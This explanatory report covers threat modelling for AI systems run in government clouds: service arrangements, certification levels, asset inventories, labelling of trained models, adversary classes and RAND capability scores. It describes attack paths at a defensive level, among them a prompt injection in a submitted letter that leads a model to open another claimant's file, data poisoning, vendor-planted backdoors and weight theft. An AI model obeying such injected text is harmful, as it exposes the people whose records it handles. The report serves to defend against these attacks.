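# Threat modelling for AI systems in government clouds: assets, adversaries and attacks on data, models and inference

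## What a government AI cloud is and what a threat model does

A government AI cloud is a set of rented computers, storage and software on which a public agency trains, adapts or runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. A company usually owns the equipment and rents it to many customers, called tenants, who share it. An agency that moves an AI system there relies on organisations it does not control for part of its security. Before moving the system, the agency needs a threat model, which is a structured account of the system's assets, the adversaries who may attack them, the paths they could take and the defences on each path. An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or loss would harm the agency, such as case files or model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves).

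Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order of 29 September, requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". It covers correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies need not alter older ones, according to the text printed in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The statutory definition of AI stands for now, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains. Anyone searching for federal guidance therefore needs both terms. This report uses "AI" because the statutes, the older guidance and the research literature do.

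### Three ways to use a model in a cloud

Cloud companies sell three types of service. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents virtual machines, disks and networks and installs everything else. Platform as a service adds software that the provider maintains, such as a database or a system for training models. Software as a service is a finished application that the customer uses over the network. AI systems are found in all three, and an agency has roughly three ways to set one up.

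The simplest arrangement is to call a vendor's hosted model. The agency's application sends a prompt to an interface operated by the model vendor, or by a cloud provider on the vendor's behalf. The operator's servers run the model on the prompt, a step known as inference, and send back the output. The agency never holds the model's weights. It controls little beyond what it sends, which of its staff may send it and what its application does with the answer. Even if the prompt is encrypted in transit, it is ordinarily readable in the memory of a machine that someone else administers.

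An agency can instead fine-tune a model in its own cloud account, which means training the model further on the agency's examples, such as past decision letters paired with senior staff's corrections. The agency loads the examples into its storage and starts a training job. The provider's platform runs the job and produces adapted weights, often as a small add-on to the original ones. If the original model is closed, the vendor normally withholds the original weights from the agency, so the adapted model runs only on that platform. The agency now has more to protect, since its account holds the examples, the adapted weights and the test set.

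The agency can instead download a model whose developer has published the weights and run it on rented graphics processors (GPUs). No outside vendor then sees the prompts, but the agency has to patch the inference software and watch for abuse itself.

| Layer | Hosted model | Fine-tuning in the agency's account | Open weights on rented GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings, chips, software that divides machines among tenants | Provider | Provider | Provider |
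| Control plane | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system and inference software | Provider or vendor | Provider | Agency |
| Original weights | Vendor | Vendor, if the model is closed | Agency holds a copy |
| Adapted weights | None | Agency sets access; provider stores and runs them | Agency |
| User accounts, permissions, settings | Agency | Agency | Agency |
| Prompts and retrieved documents | Agency chooses them; provider or vendor processes them | Agency chooses them; provider processes them | Agency |
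| Inference logs | Agency and operator may each keep some | Agency and provider may each keep some | Agency |

The top two rows stay with the cloud provider in every arrangement. The control plane is the provider's software for creating, configuring and granting access to customers' resources. When an administrator at the agency starts a GPU machine or lets a colleague read a storage folder, the request goes to the control plane, and anyone who controls it can change both the machine and access to the folder. An agency that runs its own weights no longer has to trust the model vendor, but it must still trust the cloud provider.

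Tenants also share more of the system in some cloud services than in others. On rented machines, software beneath the operating system keeps tenants apart. In a hosted model service, requests from several tenants may pass through one loaded copy of the weights on the same GPU, so keeping them separate also depends on the inference software. A threat model has to record which arrangement applies, because the word "cloud" covers both.

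Shared responsibility is the division of security duties between the cloud provider, the model vendor and the agency. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the cloud security rules for the US Defense Department, covers these duties in two documents. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is mainly for cloud providers. The *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) belongs to a companion guide for mission owners, the department's name for the offices that put their systems in a cloud. The division of duties between provider and mission owner depends on the type of service, and the provider's guide has separate tables of what falls inside each side's boundary.

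AI adds a third party, the model vendor, to this two-party scheme. For example, a vendor may keep prompts for thirty days to check for abuse, on storage that belongs to the cloud provider. Unless the contract says who must delete the prompts on time and who is responsible if they leak, the agency may find that each company assumed the other would handle it.

### What "government" adds to "cloud"

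The traditional government cloud is a separate copy of a commercial service, with its own data centres or regions and its own staff. DISA's provider guide sets minimum background investigations for provider staff and has rules on where data may be stored and under whose jurisdiction. In DISA's list of authorised services, Amazon Web Services has one government region for sensitive unclassified work and another, the Secret Region, for classified work. The Secret Region entry covers only infrastructure as a service, which excludes hosted models, so an agency relying on that entry alone would have to rent machines and run its own model weights. Google takes a different approach. According to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization*, customers deploy sensitive unclassified defence work through Assured Workloads, a product that switches on stricter security controls,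 including controls on where data are stored.

Cloud services for civilian agencies go through FedRAMP, a programme in the General Services Administration that reviews their security assessments so that each agency does not have to start from scratch. Older documents refer to FedRAMP authorization at Low, Moderate or High. On 4 May 2026, FedRAMP replaced "authorization" with "certification" and the three levels with Classes A to D (FedRAMP, 2026). The table gives the older labels, taken from FedRAMP's guide for companies, and the uses for which FedRAMP presumes each class is adequate.

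| Class | Older label | Presumed adequate for |
|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Pilots, testing and very low-risk uses, such as processing public information |
| B | Low | Most low-impact systems; some moderate or high ones with compensating controls |
| C | Moderate | Most low- and moderate-impact systems; some high ones with compensating controls |
| D | High | Most systems at any impact level |

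According to FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Class*, no class covers systems that process classified information. FedRAMP also warns against reading the class letters as security grades. The class reflects how much evidence a provider has promised to supply, and how often. FedRAMP says many companies with excellent security stop at Class A or B because the higher classes cost so much to maintain. An agency therefore cannot tell from the letter how well a service separates its tenants, and has to check the certification package.

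Low, moderate and high survive as descriptions of the agency's own system. Under two federal standards, FIPS 199 and FIPS 200, the agency rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and the system takes the highest of the three ratings:

overall impact = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

An assistant that summarises medical evidence could perhaps be down for a week without much trouble, but it is still high-impact if a leak of the evidence would do grave harm.

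Certification now comes in two types, which differ in whom an agency is likely to share a service with. Under the older type, Rev5, providers typically build a government-only version of their product. The newer type, 20x, suits companies that build on infrastructure FedRAMP has already certified, and FedRAMP expects them to use their existing commercial service. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer just a pilot, and the first full 20x certification at Class C followed by early November. Class D remained closed to 20x, though FedRAMP asked for comment on a pilot in October. Under draft rules for agencies that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, agencies should also encourage commercial services without creating incentives for government-only ones. This should bring new AI products to agencies sooner, but an agency's prompts may then share a service with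 those of the vendor's private customers, so attacks between tenants deserve more attention than the term "government cloud" suggests.

The Defense Department has its own scale, which does sort data into levels. According to DISA's *DoD Cloud Computing Security* page, the levels apply to both the department's own clouds and commercial ones.

| Impact level | Data it admits |
|---|---|
| IL2 | Unclassified information outside the controlled categories |
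| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information (CUI) |
| IL5 | CUI and unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | Classified information up to SECRET |

Missions above SECRET follow other policies. CUI is unclassified information that the government must safeguard. Knox Systems' *What Is DoD Impact Level 4?* (2026) gives personnel files, acquisition data and export-controlled technical data as examples. It also says that a FedRAMP Moderate authorization counts towards IL2 only. These definitions come from DISA's January 2025 release. DISA has revised the guide several times since, and Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* dates the current release to December 2025.

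One of those revisions may have moved the line between IL4 and IL5. Armis's *Understanding DISA's 2025 IL4/IL5 Changes* (2026) interprets the July 2025 text as reserving IL5 for systems that their owners have formally designated as national security systems and assigning all other CUI to IL4. Armis counts 588 controls at IL5 and 430 at the stricter variant of IL4. Because Armis sells cloud services to the department and has an interest in the answer, a mission owner should check DISA's own wording before choosing. The choice also matters for a fine-tuned model. A model can reproduce passages from its training examples, so it is prudent to treat weights trained on CUI as CUI.

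Australia's process for assessing cloud services is close to the American one. Assessors endorsed by the Australian Signals Directorate check a service against the government's Information Security Manual, and each agency then decides whether to use it for data up to a given classification, such as PROTECTED. France puts more weight on ownership and law. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, awards the SecNumCloud qualification, and the 2022 version requires a provider to have its seat in the European Union, keep foreign shareholdings within limits and protect customers' data from non-European law. A French threat model therefore includes a foreign court order served on the provider as a path of attack.

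### From a certified service to an authorization to operate

A certified cloud service is only one component of an agency's system. FedRAMP does not accept risk on an agency's behalf or grant an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's formal decision that a system may run. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) requires agencies to complete the authorization process themselves for any federal system that uses a certified service. In the Defense Department, DISA grants the cloud service a provisional authorization, but an authorizing official must still weigh the risk of the particular mission.

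The process follows the seven-step Risk Management Framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025), an overview of the rules for defence systems by the Pentagon-sponsored information centre CSIAC, lists the two main documents: Special Publication 800-37, which sets out the framework, and Special Publication 800-53, which catalogues the controls.

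1. Prepare: assign roles, identify the assets and assess the risks to the organisation.
2. Categorize: rate the system low, moderate or high.
3. Select: start from the baseline of controls for that rating and tailor it.
4. Implement: put the controls in place and document how.
5. Assess: have an assessor test whether they work.
6. Authorize: a senior official accepts the remaining risk or refuses it.
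7. Monitor: watch the system and its surroundings for changes that would upset the decision.

A control is a specified safeguard. For instance, SC-7 covers protecting a system's boundaries, and CA-7 covers monitoring the system continuously. The current catalogue groups its controls into twenty families, from access control to supply-chain risk. It is written for information systems in general, and NIST is still adapting it to AI through its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2026) project.

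### What a threat model decides

The rating in step 2 measures how bad a loss would be. A threat model identifies who might cause the loss and how. Neither the rating nor a baseline of controls chosen from the rating alone covers this.

The assistant that summarises medical evidence for a benefits office could be attacked by a dishonest claimant or by an administrator at the cloud provider. The claimant can reach the system only by submitting documents, but one of them might contain text that the model treats as an instruction. The administrator may be able to read the machine's memory or copy its disks, which checks on incoming documents do nothing to prevent. Strict permissions on the agency's storage do little against the claimant. The system's high-impact rating does not distinguish between these two attacks.

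The agency uses this analysis to make several decisions. It may choose open weights over a hosted model because it fears exposure at the vendor more than its own mistakes in running a server. It may also pay for dedicated machines, ask the provider for evidence about a particular boundary, or keep fewer logs. The authorizing official learns what residual risk they are accepting, meaning the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place.

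FedRAMP's May draft makes a threat model more valuable to an agency if it is specific, and nearly useless if it is generic. Under the draft, an agency may not add security requirements to a certified service unless the agency's head, or a delegate, finds a "demonstrable need", which is hard to demonstrate without naming an adversary and an attack path. The rule sensibly limits duplicated paperwork. FedRAMP exists so that hundreds of offices do not each assess the same provider, which is also a reason not to start threat modelling afresh in every agency. But FedRAMP still leaves the agency to judge whether a service suits its data, configuration and mission.

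### Three phases of a system's life

This report orders attacks by three phases of the system's life: data, model and inference. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, guidance from the American research organisation RAND, uses four stages, which overlap with these phases but don't match them exactly. Design covers securing the inputs (algorithms, data, people and computing power), Develop covers protecting training and evaluation, Deploy covers safeguarding the weights and the interfaces to them, and Operate covers monitoring once real users arrive.

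| Phase | RAND's stages | Finer steps |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The data part of Design; fine-tuning data in Develop; reference documents in Operate | Collecting, cleaning and labelling examples; building a store of documents for the model to consult |
| Model | Develop; the weights in Deploy | Pretraining, fine-tuning, evaluation, storage and release of weights |
| Inference | The interfaces in Deploy; Operate | Serving requests, connecting the model to other software, logging, monitoring, retirement |

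RAND's four stages suit a team planning its safeguards, but they separate attacks less well. Eleven of the fifteen families of controls in RAND's overview, including access control and logging, appear in all four stages. RAND repeats them because the same safeguard takes a different form at each stage. The three phases sort attacks by point of entry, and an attack usually has only one. If someone plants a false document in the store that a model retrieves from, the harm appears at inference, perhaps months later. The attack still belongs to the data phase, because the agency has its best chance to stop it when the document enters the store.

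## What must be protected: assets and trust boundaries

An asset list written from memory tends to miss the copies that software makes. Analysts therefore start with a data-flow diagram, which shows where a system keeps data, what processes the data and how it moves. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* describes five parts. A process receives data and changes or redirects it. A data store keeps data, permanently or briefly. An external entity is a person or system outside the owner's direct control. A data flow is data moving between any of these, and a trust boundary marks where the level of trust changes as data moves. In the conventions given on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a site about threat modelling, external entities are rectangles, processes are rounded rectangles, stores are parallel lines, flows are arrows and trust boundaries are dashed or dotted outlines.

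### Drawing an AI service

Suppose the benefits office's assistant for medical evidence uses a hosted model. A claimant sends a doctor's letter, and the office's intake software files it and adds its passages to a search index. When a caseworker asks for a summary, the application looks up the relevant passages, combines them with its standing instructions and sends the resulting prompt to the model. The application then shows the caseworker the answer and logs the exchange.

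The analyst draws the people and outside systems, then the office's own processes and stores, then an arrow for each data flow. Edinburgh Napier University teaches that every flow must start or end at a process. The claimant's letter therefore cannot go straight into the case files. The analyst has to draw the software that accepts it, which is also where the office can check it. Finally, the analyst adds a dashed line wherever an arrow runs between parts that different parties control or trust.

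| What moves | From | To | Trust boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's letter | Claimant | Intake software | Public to agency |
| Request for a summary | Caseworker | Application | Staff device to application |
| Passages from the letter | Search index | Application | Easily missed (see below) |
| Prompt, then summary | Application | Hosted model, and back | Agency to model operator |
| Record of the exchange | Application | Inference log | Caseworkers' data to log administrators |
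| Change of permissions | Agency administrator | Control plane | Agency to cloud provider |

The hosted model is an external entity here because the agency does not run it. If the agency ran an open-weights model on rented GPUs, the inference server would be a process inside the agency's boundary, next to a store holding the weights. The control plane is also outside the agency's control, but its commands change the agency's resources. Drawing it as a process inside the provider's boundary is therefore clearer.

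The passages from the search index are untrusted because a claimant supplied the text, and filing it did not change that. A first drawing would probably show no boundary here, since the agency owns both ends of the arrow. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* recommends treating prompt assembly as its own security boundary. A language model receives instructions and documents in one stream and may act on either, whereas conventional software can keep untrusted input separate as data.

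The placement of trust boundaries matters a great deal because many methods examine only the flows that cross them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, modelled a healthcare assistant with eight trust boundaries, including separate ones for model management and data logging. They treated flows across a boundary as possible attack paths and assumed that flows within one were secure. This keeps the work manageable, but the analysis would have missed the claimant's letter if the index and the application had shared a zone.

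The drawing should cover training as well as the path of a live request. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, by Microsoft engineers Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), includes training data stores and the systems that host them in the threat model. For the benefits office, this means adding arrows from the case files to the fine-tuning examples, from the examples to the training job, and from the training job to the server that runs the resulting model.

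### STRIDE on one data flow

The analyst then searches the finished diagram for threats. The most common checklist is STRIDE, which Microsoft wrote for its own product teams in the memo *The Threats To Our Products*. The name is an acronym for six types of threat, each violating a security property. The table applies all six to the exchange between the benefits office's application and the hosted model.

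| Threat | Property at stake | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: using another's identity | Authentication | Someone with a stolen access key sends requests as the agency's application. |
| Tampering: maliciously changing data | Integrity | An intruder alters a diagnosis in the summary on its way back. |
| Repudiation: denying an action that nobody can prove | Non-repudiation | A caseworker denies having looked up a neighbour, and the log shows only the application's shared account. |
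| Information disclosure: exposing data to the wrong people | Confidentiality | An employee of the operator reads medical passages in a stored prompt. |
| Denial of service: making the system unavailable | Availability | Someone submits huge documents until the agency exhausts its quota. |
| Elevation of privilege: gaining rights one should not have | Authorization | Text in a letter leads the model to request another claimant's file, and the application opens it with the caseworker's rights. |

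The last example is a prompt injection, an attack in which text supplied as data works as an instruction to the model. It fits STRIDE awkwardly because Microsoft's definition of tampering involves the malicious modification of data, and the letter reached the model exactly as the claimant wrote it. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents, meaning models that can act through other software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs such agents, leaves out some of the original types and splits tampering in two, according to whether hostile data enters where the software builds the prompt or where it loads and runs tools. This split is more useful to a defender than a single category for AI attacks, because different components handle the two entry points and each needs its own check.

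STRIDE also gives little indication of how serious a threat is. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, rates wasting a model's tokens as more severe when the attacker has no privileges than when the attacker has high privileges. An agency that opens an internal assistant to the public should therefore rescore the threats it has already listed.

It is harder to establish how much these methods miss, though there is one small trial. In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three methods designed for generative AI to a company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten common risks from OWASP, a software security foundation. Nine of the ten were relevant. All three methods found data poisoning, disclosure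 of sensitive information and excessive use of resources. The method based most closely on STRIDE missed prompt injection, which the other two found in all four of the AI-assisted processes. No method found the other five relevant risks, which included supply-chain weaknesses and leakage of the system prompt.

This evidence is limited because it comes from one system and the researchers themselves decided which findings matched which risks. But the supply-chain gap has a plausible cause. The methods' catalogues had no entries for third-party libraries or container images, and a model file downloaded last year is not a data flow in the running system, so it appears on the diagram only if the analyst draws the download.

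### The asset inventory

Each store and arrow on the diagram may hold or carry something worth protecting. The table gives priorities for the benefits office, assuming it fine-tunes a model on past cases and also uses a search index. A checkpoint is a snapshot of the weights saved during training. Fine-tuning often produces an adapter, a small add-on used with the unchanged original model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage, so that software can find passages on similar subjects. A retrieval index is a searchable collection of embeddings. The system prompt is the standing instructions that the application adds to each request.

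| Asset | Where copies accumulate | Who holds them | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning data | Exports from case files, cleaned and labelled versions, training storage, backups | Agency, labelling contractor, cloud provider | Confidentiality, because the examples are real cases; integrity for public data |
| Weights and checkpoints | Training folders, model registry, inference servers, backups | Vendor for closed models; agency for open or adapted ones; provider stores both | Confidentiality for closed or adapted weights; integrity for published ones |
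| Adapters | Experiment folders, model registry, developers' machines | Agency, contractor, provider | Confidentiality, because everything in them was learned from the agency's examples |
| Retrieval indexes and embeddings | Search database, replicas, snapshots, text stored beside the numbers | Agency, provider | Confidentiality for medical files; integrity for an index of public rules |
| System prompts | Code repository, configuration files, every logged request | Agency developers, contractor, model operator | Integrity, because a changed instruction affects every case |
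| Evaluation artifacts | Test repositories, shared drives, assessors' reports, logs of the models under test | Agency testers, outside assessors, model operator | Integrity, which depends partly on keeping the answers secret |
| Inference logs | Application log, operator's abuse-monitoring store, security tools, support tickets | Agency, operator, security contractor | Confidentiality |
| Credentials and signing keys | Key vault, notebooks, build systems, code repositories | Agency administrators, contractor, provider | Confidentiality, because a copied key gives its holder the owner's powers |
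| Computing capacity | No copies; reserved GPUs and request quotas | Provider owns it; agency holds an allocation | Availability |

A signing key lets a team prove that a model file is the one it approved. Someone who copies the key can sign a different file as approved, so a loss of confidentiality becomes a loss of integrity. Leaked test answers cause a similar problem. If a developer trains a model on them, the test result is no longer valid, even though nobody has changed the test.

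The number of identities with access to an asset deserves as much attention as the asset's priority. In a draft outline of controls for predictive AI (systems that classify or forecast), NIST (2026) suggests giving training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents separate identities, each with access only to the datasets, model files and computing resources it needs. The office could then let its training job read the fine-tuning examples but not the inference log.

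Some assets are not stored in files. Microsoft's list of assets includes users' safety and their trust in the output. Another such asset is staff's knowledge of how a model was built, which they take with them when they leave.

### Evaluation artifacts and inference logs

Published inventories often omit two rows of the table, inference logs and evaluation artifacts. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, arrange assets in five layers, from passwords and datasets up to network switches, but list neither. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, a framework from the American non-profit research organisation MITRE, define "AI Data" as data for training and tuning models, which excludes held-out tests and logs. An assessor could still count a log as part of the system's storage, but would then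 have no particular reason to check its contents. NIST's overlay project includes test data among the components its guidance will address, but not logs.

Evaluation is left out because it takes place before the service opens, so it doesn't appear in a diagram of live requests. The test team may also keep its material on a shared drive that nobody counts as part of the system. Logs are left out because security staff ask for them as a safeguard, so they end up listed as controls rather than assets. Microsoft soundly recommends logging prompts and context so that investigators can trace misuse to a particular input, but this creates a new store of sensitive text.

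Agencies use evaluations to decide whether to put a model into service. In its outline, NIST expects organisations not to deploy models that miss their quality metrics, so anyone who can alter the test set, the grader or the pass mark can influence that decision. Red-team findings, the results of deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave, are also sensitive because they describe attacks that worked, which an adversary could repeat until the agency fixes the weaknesses.

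An inference log records who asked what, which documents the system retrieved and what the model answered. It may bring together records that the agency otherwise keeps apart. A caseworker at the benefits office can open only her own cases, but an administrator who can read the log can read passages from everyone's. If the office deletes a claimant's file after the legal retention period, passages from it can also remain in the log for as long as the security team keeps the log. Confidentiality is therefore the first priority, though investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the entries.

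### When a model inherits the sensitivity of its data

Most assets in the inventory can take the label of the documents they contain. Model weights are harder to label because they contain no readable documents. Kressel and colleagues argue that a model's label should depend on whether exposure to sensitive data changed it. Suppose a model running on the agency's own machines processes health or tax records. If the model is the same afterwards, nothing can leak from it as a direct result. If it has changed, by whatever process, someone may be able to extract the records through well-chosen queries, so the agency must assume that the model now contains them and treat it as sensitive information.

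Luqman, Mahesh and Chattopadhyay (2024) point out in *Privacy and Security Implications of Cloud-Based AI Services* that a model trained on private data can leak it even if the data stays encrypted.

The argument is a fairly blunt precaution. It applies regardless of how much a model retained, so a small classifier that sorts letters into six categories gets the same treatment as a language model that can reproduce them. A stricter label also means that fewer people are allowed to use the model. An agency could make a case for a lower label if it trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the result, although that protection is weaker for a secret that appears in hundreds of records. Without evidence of this kind, the precaution seems right, because nobody can read through a set of weights and confirm that a name is absent.

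The argument works straightforwardly for a fine-tuned model. Training changed the weights, so they take on the sensitivity of the examples.

An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, and they keep their old label. The adapter is sensitive, and so is the combination while both are loaded. Some teams merge the adapter into the original weights to make the model simpler to run. The whole merged file is then sensitive, and anyone who has both the merged and original weights can subtract the original from the merged to recover the change.

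The argument as Kressel and colleagues state it does not cover an embedding index, because building the index does not change the embedding model. But the index is new data made from sensitive text, and it often stores the passages themselves alongside their embeddings. Even if the passages were removed, someone with the embeddings and the same model could embed a guess, such as a sentence saying that a named person has a certain illness, and see whether anything in the index lies close to it. The index should therefore keep the label of its source documents.

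The weights of a model that only processes sensitive text at inference pass the test, because the file on disk does not change. But the service around the model may keep the text in a log, in a conversation memory or in the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for text the model has already processed. The server may therefore need cleaning even if the weights keep their label. Kressel and colleagues also limit their assurance to locally run models. With a hosted model, the agency depends on the operator's promise not to keep its prompts and train on them later.

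The US Defense Department is considering letting AI companies train models on classified data. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed a report by MIT Technology Review that models in classified settings had so far only answered questions about such data. Under the plan, companies would train copies of their models on the data in accredited data centres, after trials with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. The department would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with a clearance. By September, Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, was reporting early deployments of "military-tuned" models, but that term does not necessarily mean the models were trained on classified data.

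Clearances for company staff deal with only part of the risk. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that such a model might reveal something like an agent's name to military users who are not cleared to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same report. Each document can have its own list of permitted readers, but a model cannot enforce those lists on what it learned from the documents, so a model trained on files from five restricted programmes is safe only for people cleared for all five. Retrieval avoids this if the software checks each user's rights before it fetches a passage. Brian Raymond, chief executive of Unstructured, makes that case in The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, though his company sells technology for this purpose.

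### Moving models between security levels

Once a model has a label, the usual rules for moving sensitive information apply to it. The best-known formal version is the Bell-LaPadula model. Put simply, a user or program may read only at or below its own level, and may write only at or above it. Information can therefore move up but never down. If a higher number means greater sensitivity, a cautious rule for training is:

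label(trained model) = max(label(original weights), label(training data))

A public model fine-tuned on SECRET reports becomes SECRET. If the data also come from restricted programmes, the model takes on the restrictions of every programme as well as the highest classification level in the data.

Kressel and colleagues note that this affects how teams release software. Developers write code in a less protected environment, test it in another and promote it to production, where the real data are. Code moves upwards, as Bell-LaPadula allows. But when a fine-tuned model misbehaves in production, the developers would like to copy it down to their own machines to find the fault. That breaks the rule if the model was trained on production data, as does sending production logs down to serve as test cases. On the Defense Department's scale, a team could not copy an adapter trained on CUI at IL4 into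 an IL2 account, however small the file.

The practical approach is to bring the original model and the training code up to the level where the data is held, train there and keep the resulting adapter there. Developers at lower levels can work with invented records. When the vendor releases a better model, the agency brings it up to the same level and trains a new adapter. The agency must also record which data went into each adapter, because someone examining one later cannot tell from its contents what classification label it should have.

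Bell-LaPadula protects only confidentiality. It permits a poisoned model to move from a public website into a SECRET system, because nothing secret has moved down. The agency has to use other means to check the integrity of whatever moves up.

### Aggregation

So far, each collection has taken the label of its most sensitive item. That label can be too low, because a set of items can reveal something more sensitive than any item in it. This is called aggregation. Suppose three people in a military transport office use a hosted model for unclassified work. One asks for a summary of a port's published crane capacities, another for a translation of the local customs form, and the third asks about vaccinations for the same region. Each prompt reveals little on its own, but someone reading all three, with the dates and the users' names, might work out where a unit is going and roughly when.

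label(collection) ≥ max(labels of its items)

The inference log collects such prompts, and a shared service's log collects a wider range of them. The Defense Department's GenAI.mil platform handled only unclassified tasks in April 2026, according to The News International. That limit applies to each task and does not settle how to label a log of all of them. If the model is commercially hosted, the operator may also hold the log. The operator's staff have no reason to connect a crane with a vaccine, but an intelligence service that obtained the log would.

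Guidance on this for AI systems is scarce. NIST's outline lists Information Fragmentation (SI-23) among the controls it may include. This control splits information across several systems so that an intruder who breaks into one gets only part of it. An agency could keep separate logs for each office, or delete prompts after a few weeks. Both measures also hinder defenders, who may need to search several offices' logs together, going back some time, to notice a patient attacker.

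Aggregation is also easy to overuse as a reason for classifying logs. Almost any large log might reveal something when its entries are combined, and an agency that classified them all would struggle to investigate its own incidents. A sensible test is to write down the conclusion a reader could draw and the entries needed to draw it. The transport office can do that in a sentence. If the benefits office cannot, the medical evidence in its log is still enough reason to protect it.

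## Who attacks: adversary classes, their access and their capability

To assess who would attack each asset and whether they could reach it, a threat model describes an adversary by five properties: starting position, access, knowledge of the model, capability and goal. Starting position is where the adversary stands relative to the trust boundaries before the attack begins. Access is what they can read, change or send from there. Knowledge ranges from none to a full copy of the weights. Capability is the money, skill, time and equipment they can use.

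A dishonest claimant to the benefits office starts outside the agency, can submit documents and sees only the decision letter. He probably knows nothing about the model and has a few hundred dollars to spend. He wants a payment, so he threatens the integrity of one summary. A foreign intelligence service also starts outside, but it may know from contract notices which model the office uses, and it can pay specialists for a year. It wants the medical records of people in sensitive jobs, so it threatens the confidentiality of the whole store, and it would prefer to go undetected.

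### Four classes, by position

The table sorts adversaries into four classes by starting position and shows what each would reach first in the benefits office's system.

| Class | Starting position | Assets reached first |
|---|---|---|
| External | Outside the agency, its suppliers and its cloud; uses whatever the public can reach | Search index, through submitted documents; request quota; staff credentials, through deceptive messages |
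| Supply-chain | At or behind an organisation that makes something the agency installs or trains on | Downloaded weights, software libraries, bought or public training data, evaluation tools |
| Insider | Inside a trust boundary, with access that the agency, provider or vendor granted | Case files, fine-tuning examples, adapters, inference logs, evaluation artifacts |
| Cross-tenant | In another customer's account on the same infrastructure | Data in shared caches and GPU memory; computing capacity |

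Some people fit two classes. An employee of the model vendor who reads the office's stored prompts is an insider, because the vendor gave her that access. If she plants a backdoor in the model before the office receives it, she is a supply-chain attacker. AI agents also count as insiders when the agency has delegated access to them.

An adversary can also change class during an attack. A foreign service that steals a caseworker's password gains an insider's access, because it can open whatever the caseworker can. Background checks on staff do not prevent this, but login keys that a thief cannot copy would help, as would an alarm on unusual downloads. The same service could instead set up a front company and rent machines from the office's cloud provider, which would make it a cross-tenant adversary. That is harder in a government-only region, where the provider screens its customers, than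 in a commercial service. Because adversaries can move between classes, a threat model should have one row for each position, rather than each named enemy, and note who could plausibly reach it.

### RAND's scale of capability

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) defines five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind an operation, because "sophisticated attacker" can mean almost anything. The table condenses these definitions, which are reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting the know-how behind AI models. The figures are approximate upper limits.

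| Level | People and time | Budget | What they start with | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional experience, several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority targets |
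| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access; insiders have far fewer resources but significant access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
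| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

RAND also matches each level with a security level meant to withstand it.

One country can appear at more than one level, because the leading states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year but reserve OC5 for a few targets. An agency worried about such a state has to judge how high a priority it would be for that state. A benefits office would probably never justify an OC5 operation, but a military model trained on secret reports might.

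RAND groups criminal gangs and disgruntled employees in OC3 because it judged that defending against either takes a comparable investment. The safeguards only partly overlap. A threat model organised by the attacker's position needs separate rows for the gang and the employee.

### What the experts thought each level could do

RAND asked experts to score 38 attack vectors, or ways of helping to steal a model's weights, at each level of attacker capacity. A score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success. Each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker has not yet discovered, and model extraction means rebuilding a model from its answers. These are ten of the scores.

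| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (deceiving staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws for which a patch exists | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompts that make the system run code | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Less secure copies of sensitive data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
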